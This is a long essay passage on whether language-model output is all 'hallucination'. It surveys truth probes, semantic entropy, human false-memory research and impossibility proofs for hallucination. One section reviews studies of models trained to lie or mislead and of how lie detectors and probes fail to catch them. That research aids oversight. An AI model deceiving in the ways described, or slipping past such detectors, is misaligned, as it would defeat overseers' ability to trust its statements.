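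Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes failed on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that classified 83% of the original scientific statements correctly got only 41% of the negated ones right, which is worse than guessing at random. Adding the original scientific statements and hundreds of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53%. They concluded that the probe had probably learned some other property that accompanied truth in its training sentences. For example, a probe that responds to whether "Rome" and "Italy" belong together will do well on "Rome is in Italy" and fail on "Rome is not in Italy".

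LLaMA is now an old model, but newer work partly confirms this criticism and partly explains it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements at every layer. Probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of nearly 0 on negated statements, which means they separated true from false almost perfectly but rated the false ones higher. In the middle layers, probes trained without negation worked well on negated statements too. Plausibly, the early layers register which words belong together and later layers take account of "not". But this doesn't fully explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, since they used only late layers.

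Results on transfer to new topics conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three small models and found that a probe trained on one set of trivia questions worked on other sets of the same type, but that probes generally failed on new kinds of task. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, than probes trained on questions from that exam. Both papers used versions of the same Llama model, so the choice of training examples evidently matters a lot.

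*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may reconcile such findings. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but some did poorly on other kinds. One trained on an unusual type of lying scored about 0.28 on the paper's main collection of statements. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them. This suggests that a general signal exists alongside more specialized ones, and that a probe trained on a narrow set of examples tends to pick up the specialized ones. Probes also transferred less well in assistants than in base models between ordinary falsehoods and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Post-training apparently made the models represent sycophantic falsehoods less like other falsehoods.

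A yes-or-no probe may also be the wrong tool. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that models hold knowledge as probabilities and that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions, so it uses a classifier with more than two categories. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the vectors. To test whether the model uses that information to generate text, researchers need interventions like those on the familiar-name features.

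Probes can also monitor a long answer while the model is writing it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes to classify each name, date or similar item as supported or invented, and tests them on medical questions and mathematical reasoning that were not in their training data. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also scores individual tokens, but uses a small neural network instead of the usual linear classifier. It reports that this network detects more hallucinations and trains faster. Both methods read the model's internal activity, but they learn to classify it from examples labeled as supported or not by outside sources.

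### Measuring how much the answers vary

Another approach needs no access to the model's vectors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They asked the model the same question several times and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied.

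Varied wording alone doesn't count. If the model answers "Paris" and then "It's Paris", the two replies go into one group, because each implies the other. A second language model makes that judgment. The program then takes the share P(c) of answers in each group c and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose we ask the model ten times what Orla Venstrand's job is, and it answers "harbour clerk" seven times and "harbour master" three times. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. The same calculation gives these results for three other questions, again with invented answers:

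| Question | Ten answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, in four wordings used 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 | 0 |
| What is the clerk's job? | "harbour clerk" 7 times, "harbour master" 3 times | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| When was the clerk born? | ten different dates | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| How much of their brains do people use? | 10%, in four wordings used 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 | 0 |

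The model looks less certain about Paris than about the clerk's job when we count distinct wordings, but counting distinct meanings corrects this. The birthday gets the highest possible score for ten answers, ln 10. But the myth about the brain gets the same score as Paris, because the model repeats it every time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic word problems. Its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.79. Entropy over the exact wordings scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. The classifier did worse on question sets it hadn't trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples. The 0.79 includes errors that the model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy can't catch, so the method should do better on confabulations alone.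 It also worked on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 fairly obscure people.

The grouping step can mistakenly separate answers that agree. A model asked when the company BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program treated these as different answers and flagged a confabulation.

The models in that test are now well out of date, but the distinction it relies on still holds for newer ones. In the two-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues, requiring the answers to agree removed many errors but left many others. Cheang and colleagues found that methods based on consistency perform poorly on associated errors, just as probes do. In a University of Oxford statement (2024), Farquhar said that his team's method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

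Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as giving one. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a method from the same Oxford group that needs less computation because it uses probes to estimate the semantic entropy. It would have the same blind spot, since it estimates the same quantity.

### Asking the model itself

A model can also estimate its own knowledge. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and also had models judge one of their own answers after seeing several alternatives. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) objects that work of this kind doesn't teach a model to decline when its estimate is low. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, having models judge their own answers had an AUROC of 0.70, though the method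 seemed to improve with model size.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, including GPT-3. The models could recognize the limits of their knowledge to some extent, but people were considerably better at it.

A model's statements about its knowledge can also differ from what its internal activity indicates. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure that it knew a given name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its features distinguished them from known ones. They also looked for a feature that predicts when an assistant's answer will be wrong. The best one in a small Gemma assistant had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to sentences about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Farquhar and colleagues draw a similar conclusion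 from how much sampled answers vary. In their view, models are better at recognizing what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but they aren't aware of this ability.

Later assistants can judge their own statements reasonably well when asked. In 2025 Anthropic tested ways of detecting lies and found that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even for lies its developers had trained it to tell. Additional honesty training raised this to 0.88. However, these tests involve lying, where the model has usually stored the correct answer. A model that mistakenly associates Obama's birth with Chicago has no better answer stored to compare it with.

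### Whether hallucinating models show signs of deception

In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that hallucinating models failed a "lie detector test" because researchers reportedly saw deception-related features in them. He infers that a hallucinating model knows what it is doing. He doesn't name the researchers or the model, so readers can't check the reported finding against its source. Ferrando and colleagues and Anthropic's team traced invented answers feature by feature, and their explanations involve familiar names and suppressed refusals, not deception.

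Such a result may also not mean what Alexander takes it to mean. Many lie detectors are truth probes, trained to recognize when a statement is false. If one responds to an invented birthday, it may be detecting falsehood or uncertainty, even if the model has no intention to mislead. Conversely, Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive by making statements that are misleading but not false.

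Current lie detectors for language models often fail on harder tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag false answers reliably, especially when they had to separate true from false answers by the same character.

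*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and confirmed each hidden belief from the model's written reasoning. On these models, the detectors that used internal activity or token probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning still had 82% accuracy, averaged over lies and honest statements, but partly because confirming beliefs this way favored those that show up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

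Alexander's more modest claim is that a model gives its real best guess while "knowing" that the guess is probably wrong. If "knowing" means that the model's internal activity marks the answer as uncertain, the evidence supports him for the clerk's birthday but not for Obama and Chicago, where the activity looks much as it does for a fact.

### Which errors are separable

The experiments leave some kinds of false answer easy to separate from recalled facts and others very hard.

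| Kind of false answer | Example | Can a detector separate it from a recalled fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about an unfamiliar subject | the clerk's birthday | usually (AUROC 0.81 to 0.93 with probes) |
| Familiar name, missing fact | a paper by Karpathy | perhaps; the "known answer" features were weaker in one traced case |
| Wrong fact from a strong association | Obama born in Chicago | poorly (AUROC 0.57 to 0.69 with probes) |
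| Myth learned from the training text | people use 10% of their brains | not by comparing repeated answers |
| Unlucky draw | "The capital of France is Lyon" | not before the draw; afterwards by its low probability |

Sampling a wrong word by chance exactly fits the claim that one process produces both true and false answers. If the network gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.01 and the program draws it, the network has done the same computation as when the program draws "Paris". The true and false sentences differ only because of the random number used in the draw.

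When a model invents a birthday, it uses the same sampling loop as when it recalls one, but the network draws less on the name, different features are active, and the probabilities are spread over many dates. The claim that the model does "precisely the same" thing in both cases is therefore wrong about most answers of this kind, at least in the models whose internals researchers have studied. A defender can still say that the broad process is the same, but the disagreement is then about how similar two processes must be to count as the same.

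However, the division researchers found between recalled and guessed answers doesn't match the division between true and false ones. "Chicago" looks like recall inside the model although it is false, and September 10 would look like a guess even if it were the clerk's birthday. So the evidence also counts against the idea that a separate mechanism produces falsehoods.

The division between recalled and invented answers also doesn't match Lewis's test of whether an answer would have changed if the fact had been different. If Obama had been born in Seattle and had the same career, the association with Chicago would be just as strong, and a model that relied on it would still answer "Chicago". The answer comes from recall, but it doesn't depend on where he was born. It would count as a hallucination under a definition that covers only outputs unrelated to the fact they state, while a definition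 based on the network's internal route would group it with "Paris".

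## Constructive perception and memory in humans

People also make mistakes like the one about Obama and Chicago. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for almost a century, and many think the brain builds every experience and memory, accurate or not, from incomplete information. If they are right, the same process normally produces both true and false results in minds, and finding such a process in a language model isn't enough reason to call all its output hallucination. But some of the same scientists call ordinary perception a kind of hallucination, which seems to support the thesis.

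### Perception as a corrected guess

In the late 19th century, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is unconscious inference. The eye receives only light, and a small object nearby can produce the same pattern of light there as a large object far away. The brain has to infer which object is present, too quickly and automatically for the person to notice.

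Predictive processing is a modern version of this idea. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, explains it in Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Reality*. The brain constantly predicts the signals that its senses will send. It compares each prediction with the signal that arrives, and uses the difference, the prediction error, to update its guess about what is out there. What the person sees is the brain's current best guess. The more reliable the signals are, the more they change the guess. For a single quantity, such as the distance to a mug, a simple version of the update is

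new guess = old guess + k × (signal − old guess)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and *k*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight the brain gives to its senses. Suppose someone expects the mug to be 40 cm away, and the signal from her eyes indicates 50 cm. In good light *k* might be 0.9, which moves the guess to 49 cm. At dusk *k* might be 0.3, which moves the guess only to 43 cm. If *k* were 0, the guess would stay at 40 cm wherever the mug was.

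Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination", with prediction errors providing the control. In an ordinary hallucination, the senses no longer tie the brain's predictions to their causes in the world, as happens in the formula when *k* approaches 0. The philosopher Andy Clark holds much the same theory, but in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (Clark, 2019) he says he sometimes thinks it would be better to call hallucination "uncontrolled perception". That phrase describes the same theory and sounds much less alarming.

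Some evidence comes from photographs reduced to black and white blotches. In Seth's example, most people see only blotches until they look at the original photograph of a butterfly on some berries, and then they can see the butterfly in the blotches too. The light reaching their eyes hasn't changed, so the difference must come from what they now expect. In 2015 Christoph Teufel and colleagues gave this task to patients with early-stage psychosis who were prone to hallucinations. After seeing the originals, the patients recognized more of the blotchy pictures than healthy people did. Seth infers that the patients' brains give more weight to expectations. If so, the tendency that makes them hallucinate also helped them see what was really in the pictures, which is good evidence that hallucination and accurate perception have a common source.

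In another experiment, Seth's laboratory gave volunteers a headset that showed them live video of the room around them. At some point the researchers secretly switched to a panoramic recording of the same room, and most volunteers went on experiencing it as real. What they saw no longer depended on the room, so if someone had moved a chair after the switch, they would still have seen it in its old place. Similarly, someone who reads a fluent sentence about a clerk's birthday can't tell from the sentence alone whether it depends on the actual date.

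Seth doesn't think that any of this makes the world unreal. A bus is solid whether or not anyone perceives it, and only the way it looks is a controlled hallucination. Big Questions Online's *Is Perception a ‘Controlled Hallucination’?* (2017) reports that Seth and Clark, at a conference in Cambridge, denied that a sharp line separates hallucination from ordinary perception but didn't claim that all experience is an illusion. A critical column, Philosophy Now's *Perception as a Controlled Hallucination*, notes that the claim becomes "radically disturbing" if one sets aside the word "controlled". People who cite Seth to support the all-hallucination thesis usually have to set that word aside.

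In a passage from his 2021 book, reproduced in Coventry University's *interpretations of sensory signals*, Seth makes the stronger claim that the brain's predictions, rather than sensory signals, determine what a person experiences. But the signals correct the predictions, so the experience still depends on the scene, as Lewis required for seeing.

A defender of the thesis could make better use of the theory by arguing that human perception is controlled hallucination and a language model's output is uncontrolled hallucination. This argument has some merit. Pretraining corrects a model's predictions much as prediction errors correct the brain's, but nothing similar corrects them when the model later answers a question. Search results and supplied documents restore some control because they add text that the model didn't write.

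However, this argument compares answering a question with seeing. Someone who names the capital of France with her eyes shut relies on memory and gets no correction from her senses either, so human memory is a closer comparison than perception.

### Memories rebuilt from fragments

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett wrote in 1932 that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction" and is hardly ever exact (quoted in the University of Waterloo's *What I remember*). His best-known experiment used "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale that his British participants found strange. According to *Experiments on Remembering* (2010), the online edition of a chapter from Bartlett's book, each person usually retold the story after 15 minutes and then at longer and longer intervals. According to Study Mind's study notes, *Bartlett (Memory)*, 20 participants read the story twice.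 The longest interval was almost ten years, and 17 of the 20 dropped or changed the title.

DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* gives a version of the story in which a young man goes to a battle with a party of warriors. They say he has been hit, but he feels nothing and realizes they are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. It also gives one participant's retelling after 20 hours. In the retelling, the enemy are the ghosts and the injured person is just "some one", so nothing explains why the young man dies. Yet the black thing still comes out of his mouth, and he still dies around dawn. The participant made the plot more like an ordinary battle, but he could hardly have produced the strangest detail without having read the story.

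Bartlett's evidence was thin by modern standards. *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) points out that he published sample retellings but no averages, and that later researchers had failed to replicate his results. In one of those later studies, recall improved over repeated tests when the delays were short. The first successful replication, *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (Bergman and Roediger, 1999), followed his procedure closely and tested people after 15 minutes, a week and, for those who could still be reached, six months. As time passed, people forgot more of the story and distorted a larger share of what they still recalled. At long delays, they also added new material.

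*Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory supports the conclusion readers have often drawn from him, that memory is unreliable in general, because he also reported impressively accurate recall and tried to explain it. Wagoner adds in *The Constructive Mind* that Bartlett thought construction worked together with what people retain from the past and was never invention out of nothing. This resembles the view of a language model as a lossy copy, in which some facts survive and guesswork fills the gaps.

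In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed how easily outside information can enter a memory. They had 45 students watch seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the verb was "smashed into", 34.0 when it was "hit", and 31.8 when it was "contacted".

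The cars' actual speeds hardly affected the estimates, which depended more on the wording of the question, even though the participants had watched the collisions only minutes earlier. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, one at 20 mph, one at 30 and two at 40. The average estimate for the crash at 20 mph was 37.7 mph, higher than the 36.1 mph average for one of the crashes at 40.

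The speed estimates could reflect a bias in answering rather than a change in memory, because someone unsure whether to say 30 or 40 may choose 40 after hearing "smashed". So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students and one film. They asked a third of the students about the speed using "smashed", asked another third using "hit", and didn't ask the rest. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 of those who hadn't been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer propose that information from the event and information from the question merge over time, until people can no longer tell which source a detail came from. Even so, about two-thirds of the "smashed" group correctly said they had seen no glass.

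People can also arrive at the same false report in different ways. *Misinformation and Memory* (Loftus and Hoffman, 1989) argues that in most experiments of this kind, people mainly accept the suggestion as true, damage to the original memory plays some part, and pure guessing plays little or none. *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (Belli, Lindsay and colleagues, 1994) reports that some people remembered suggested details as things they had seen, even after being warned that what they were told after the event might include misleading suggestions.

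### Remembering a word that nobody said

The closest human counterpart to a language model's factual errors comes from Roediger and McDermott's experiments. They read lists of words aloud to 36 students and asked them to write down what they remembered after each list, without guessing. Each list was built around a word that it left out. For example, one list contained words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard, and on 40% of the lists they also wrote down the missing word.

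Later they saw a mixture of old and new words and rated how sure they were that each had been on a list.

| Kind of word | Judged to have been on a list | Judged so with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Heard on a list | 86% | 75% |
| The missing word | 84% | 58% |
| Unrelated new word | 2% | almost never |

In a second experiment, 30 students heard lists of 15 words. They recalled the missing word for 55% of the lists, and words from the middle of the lists 47% of the time. For each word they later recognized, they said whether they remembered hearing it or just knew it had been there. When they had already tried to recall the list, they claimed to remember hearing 72% of the missing words they recognized, the same share as for words that had been on the list.

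The experiments built on a 1959 study by James Deese. He found that the more often the words on a list made other people think of the missing word, the more often participants falsely recalled it, with a correlation of 0.87. One list produced no false recalls, and its associations ran mostly from the missing word, "butterfly", to the words on the list rather than the other way around. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and also found large differences in how often they produced false memories. A language model that answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born makes the same kind of mistake. In both cases, a strong association produces a plausible but wrong answer, and confidence doesn't reveal the error.

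These errors become harder to catch over time. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that people gradually forget the words they really heard, but their recall of the missing word tends to stay high or increase. Repeated testing also tends to increase false recall. Asking a witness the same question several times may therefore reinforce a false memory rather than expose it, just as sampling a model repeatedly fails to expose its consistent mistakes.

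Some psychologists doubt that people in these experiments have false memories. Miller and Wolford (1999) replicated the effect but suggested that people may require less evidence to say a word was on a list when it fits the list's theme. A participant would then say "sleep" was on the list because it seems likely, without remembering hearing it. Participants' claims to remember hearing the word are evidence against this explanation, but only if they applied a strict standard when making those claims.

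### Whether remembering is a kind of imagining

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a memory if people rebuild their memories each time they remember. In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that remembering an event requires a causal link to the original experience, through a trace that the experience left behind. In one of their examples, a man sees a car accident and later loses his memory of it after a blow to the head. A stage hypnotist then makes an audience that includes the man believe they were once in a car accident. By coincidence, the details the hypnotist invents match the accident the man saw. The man's account is now accurate, but he doesn't remember the accident, because his account comes from the hypnotist and not from what he saw.

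Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering requires a causal link. He holds that to remember is to imagine an event from one's own past, using a system that produces mostly accurate results. He relies partly on evidence that people use much the same brain network to recall the past and to imagine the future. On his view, someone can remember a childhood birthday party even if all her information about it comes from photographs and family stories, as long as her memory system put it together reliably. The man in the audience still doesn't remember the accident, because accepting a hypnotist's suggestion isn't a reliable way to learn about the past.

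Causal theorists can cite false recall of words missing from the list as evidence for memory traces. Sarah Robins argues that an error like falsely recalling "sleep" depends on people having retained much of the list, since otherwise they would have no reason to produce that word rather than another. She thinks a theory without traces has trouble explaining this pattern. Michaelian can accept that traces exist and usually contribute, but still deny that every case of remembering needs one that goes back to the event.

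Both theories are about a person's memories of their own life. A language model has no such life, but the theories still suggest how to sort its answers. By a causal standard, "Paris" is like a real memory, while a date that happened to be the clerk's real birthday would be like the hypnotized man's account. By a reliability standard, the classification depends on whether recalling capitals and inventing birthdays count as separate processes, which is the generality problem again.

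Michaelian's theory comes close to the one-process claim, because he thinks that remembering is imagining. But he still distinguishes remembering from confabulation, which he attributes to an unreliable process even when the result is true. So a philosopher can reject the idea of a separate process for true memories without calling every memory a confabulation.

### Judging where a memory came from

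If people build accurate and inaccurate memories in similar ways, they need some way to tell them apart. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye coined the term "reality monitoring" for how people judge whether they perceived something or only imagined it. They proposed that memories of perceived events tend to include more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events include more traces of the mental effort that produced them. For example, someone who wonders whether she locked the door or only meant to may try to remember how the key felt.

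This judgment can go wrong. Roediger and McDermott suggest that students may have thought of "sleep" while listening to the list and later mistaken the thought for a word they heard. In their second experiment, one student noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a word that wasn't there. She was the only one who never falsely recalled a missing word, and the researchers replaced her with another participant. Hers is a single case, but it fits the idea that people can monitor their memories better when they know what to look for.

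Brain imaging gives some support to Johnson and Raye's proposal. Bernstein and Loftus, in *How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False*, report that true memories involve more activity in sensory regions of the brain than false ones do, and that regions at the front of the brain seem to help people reject false memories. In epileptic patients with electrodes in their brains, gamma waves, which are fast electrical rhythms, best distinguished correctly recalled words from incorrectly recalled ones. But researchers find these differences by averaging over many trials, and in 2009 Bernstein and Loftus knew of no way to tell whether a single memory was true.

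The contents of a memory don't reliably show whether it is true either. Reports of true memories contain more sensory detail on average, but suggestion can add such detail to false ones. In a study by Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell, 25% of participants came to believe over three interviews that they had once been lost in a shopping mall as a child, although their parents said it had never happened. In another study, an advertisement led some people to believe that they had shaken hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, which can't have happened because he is a Warner Brothers character.

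Bernstein and Loftus conclude that "all memory is false to some degree", which is about as close as psychology comes to the thesis that all memory is hallucination. They immediately add that the job of researchers, and of everyone else, is to work out which part of a memory reflects reality and which reflects inference and bias.

The paper *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* describes hallucination in language models as something like a failure of reality monitoring. The model generates content from what it learned in training and passes it off as an answer supported by evidence. The paper compares this to a brain that mistakes its own signals for evidence from outside, as when someone imagines a danger and then takes a racing heart as proof that the danger is real. It argues that a language model has nothing at the point of output to separate the two kinds of content, and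 it proposes to add a gate that does. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

*A* is how closely three answers to the same question agree, *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. If *S* is above 0.55, the gate blocks the answer.

Three older OpenAI models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of 50 test questions without any help. With the gate and an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, the rate fell to between 0% and 4%. The instruction accounted for most of this reduction, as the rate was 0% to 6% with the instruction alone and 18% to 24% with the gate alone. The gate did worst when two supplied sources contradicted each other. The model would choose one of them and repeat its answer consistently, with scores of at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26.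 Even those minimum scores give an *S* of about 0.54, just low enough to pass the gate.

The gate is also only loosely comparable to reality monitoring, in which a person separates what she experienced from what she imagined. The gate mostly checks whether an answer is stable and shares words with a document. In a second test, with 100 questions and no documents, the paper counted every answer as a hallucination, whether or not it was correct. By that standard, anyone who names the capital of France from memory is hallucinating. The familiar-name signals that researchers found inside Gemma and Claude are a closer counterpart to reality monitoring, because they affect whether an assistant answers from memory. But a feeling of familiarity can also mislead people, as it may have done with "sleep".

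### Whether human and model errors have the same causes

Gary Marcus thinks the comparison is misleading. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think something through, take drugs or have mental disorders. Marcus argues that language models have no intentions, egos, financial interests or moods, and instead make errors because they can't distinguish truth from falsehood, reason reliably or check their own work.

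Most items on that list separate people from models, but misremembering does so less clearly. The students who wrote down "sleep" had no motive to deceive and weren't ill. They combined what they remembered of the word list with a strong association, and they couldn't tell the result from a real memory. This closely resembles a model's error about a familiar name, and Marcus doesn't explain how the two differ. His point about checking has also weakened, because models with search can now look up some of their claims, as people do, though they still make many mistakes when they do so.

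His argument is stronger for inventions such as the clerk's birthday. Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the missing word on 40% of the lists, but they wrote down any other word they hadn't heard on only 14%. They had been told not to guess, and they mostly left out what they didn't remember. Researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 similar instructions when they asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it produced three different dates. Among people, inventing facts this freely is more typical of certain patients with brain damage, who fill gaps in memory with stories they believe. Neurologists call this confabulation, and some AI researchers also use the word for a model's arbitrary answers.

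Marcus also argues that human errors don't excuse the errors of machines. He wants AI to reason reliably about the world, and a machine that misremembers as people do would fall short of that. He is right, and the psychology of memory doesn't suggest otherwise. A court that knows about Loftus's experiments looks for evidence beyond a witness's confidence, and a biographer using a chatbot should also check its claims against other evidence.

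The human case mainly helps those who accept that one process produces both true and false output but call only some of that output "hallucination". Seth and Clark need the word "controlled" to distinguish seeing a mug from hallucinating one, and Michaelian needs reliability to distinguish memory from confabulation. Psychologists who think that people construct all their memories still count the false ones separately. Roediger and McDermott reported that students recalled "bed", which they had heard, and also "sleep", which nobody had said. They couldn't have reported that difference if they had called every recalled word a false memory.

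## What the impossibility proofs show

A theorem about how often language models hallucinate has to define which outputs are errors, as Roediger and McDermott did when they counted recalling "bed" as correct and recalling "sleep" as an error. Several published proofs conclude that hallucination is unavoidable, but they define hallucination differently and make different assumptions, so "unavoidable" means something different in each.

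### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary pieces of information that they call factoids. One of their examples is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No rule would let anyone work this out from other facts. In their idealized world, a factoid is true if the source of the training text has some chance of producing it, and every other factoid is a hallucination. They make four main assumptions:

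- Every training document is true, contains at most one factoid and comes from a source that never changes.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- False factoids vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, no factoid missing from the data is more likely to be true than any other.

The model must also be calibrated in a special sense. If it produces each factoid in a group with a probability of one in a million, those factoids must on average have that probability in the source text. A model can meet this condition without distinguishing the true factoids in the group from the false ones.

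The proof uses a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. If she sets aside one record at random, there is a 20% chance that its species is absent from the other 99. So there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird she sees will belong to a species new to her.

Likewise, if 20% of the factoids in a training set appear only once, about 20% of further text from the same source will contain factoids that the training set lacks. A calibrated model has to give unseen factoids about that much probability in total. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

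hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model departs from the condition above. The last two terms allow for lucky guesses and for chance variation in the training sample. With a million documents, an *M* of 0.5, miscalibration of 0.05, and a million possible hallucinations for every fact, the bound is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.44.

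Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be much higher. They describe a simple algorithm that picks an unseen factoid at random with probability *M* and otherwise repeats a fact from its training data. This algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most *M*. In the example, at least half of its output would be true.

The proof doesn't cover facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get those wrong. They also warn against concluding from their result that hallucination is inevitable. The result applies to calibrated models, and they point out that post-training reduces hallucination but makes models less calibrated.

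### Why writing truths is harder than recognizing them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a more general bound by comparing two tasks. One is to generate statements. The other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, in a test where half the statements are valid ones from the source text and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it would generate that statement with a probability above a certain threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

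error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that it classifies wrongly, and the factor of 2 appears because valid statements make up only half the test. |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often the same statements occur in the source text.

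Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the training sample includes only 800 of them. There are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. "I don't know" is also valid, although the source never uses it. A model that has memorized the 800 birthdays states each with a probability of 0.001. For each of the other 200 people, it divides the same probability evenly among all 365 dates. The probability of each statement about those 200 people is just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the true ones. It therefore misjudges a fifth of the valid statements in the test, or a tenth of all the statements in the test.

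Doubling the misclassification rate of 0.1 gives 0.2, |V|/|E| is about 0.003, and δ is 0 because the model states the 800 birthdays exactly as often as the source does. Subtracting the last two from 0.2 shows that the model's error rate must be at least 0.197. The actual rate is 0.199, since the model talks about the 200 people a fifth of the time and picks the right date only once in 365 tries.

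The same example shows why the proof works. A fifth of the source text lies below the model's threshold. If δ is 0, a fifth of the model's output must lie there too. Only 200 of the 73,000 birthday statements below the threshold are true, and none of those 200 can have a probability above 1/364,000, so almost all of that fifth must consist of false statements.

A model that always abstains makes no errors, which the bound allows because of δ. The table compares four models in this world.

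| Model | 2 × misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses dates for the other 200 people | 0.2 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| Only repeats the 800 birthdays | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| Says "I don't know" instead of guessing | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |

The last three models never state a falsehood, but none of them imitates the source text well. The one that always abstains imitates it worst, because it puts all its probability on a sentence that never appears in the source.

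Pretraining pushes δ towards 0. If a model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor slightly above 1, and reducing the others to compensate, would lower the training loss. Training that can still make such an easy improvement hasn't finished. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect errors from any well-trained base model, but not from every assistant, since post-training can reward abstention instead of imitation. (The scoring rules that discourage abstention are a choice that people make, and no theorem requires them.)

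The bound also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. For questions with exactly one right answer among *C* choices and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without δ:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible misclassification rate

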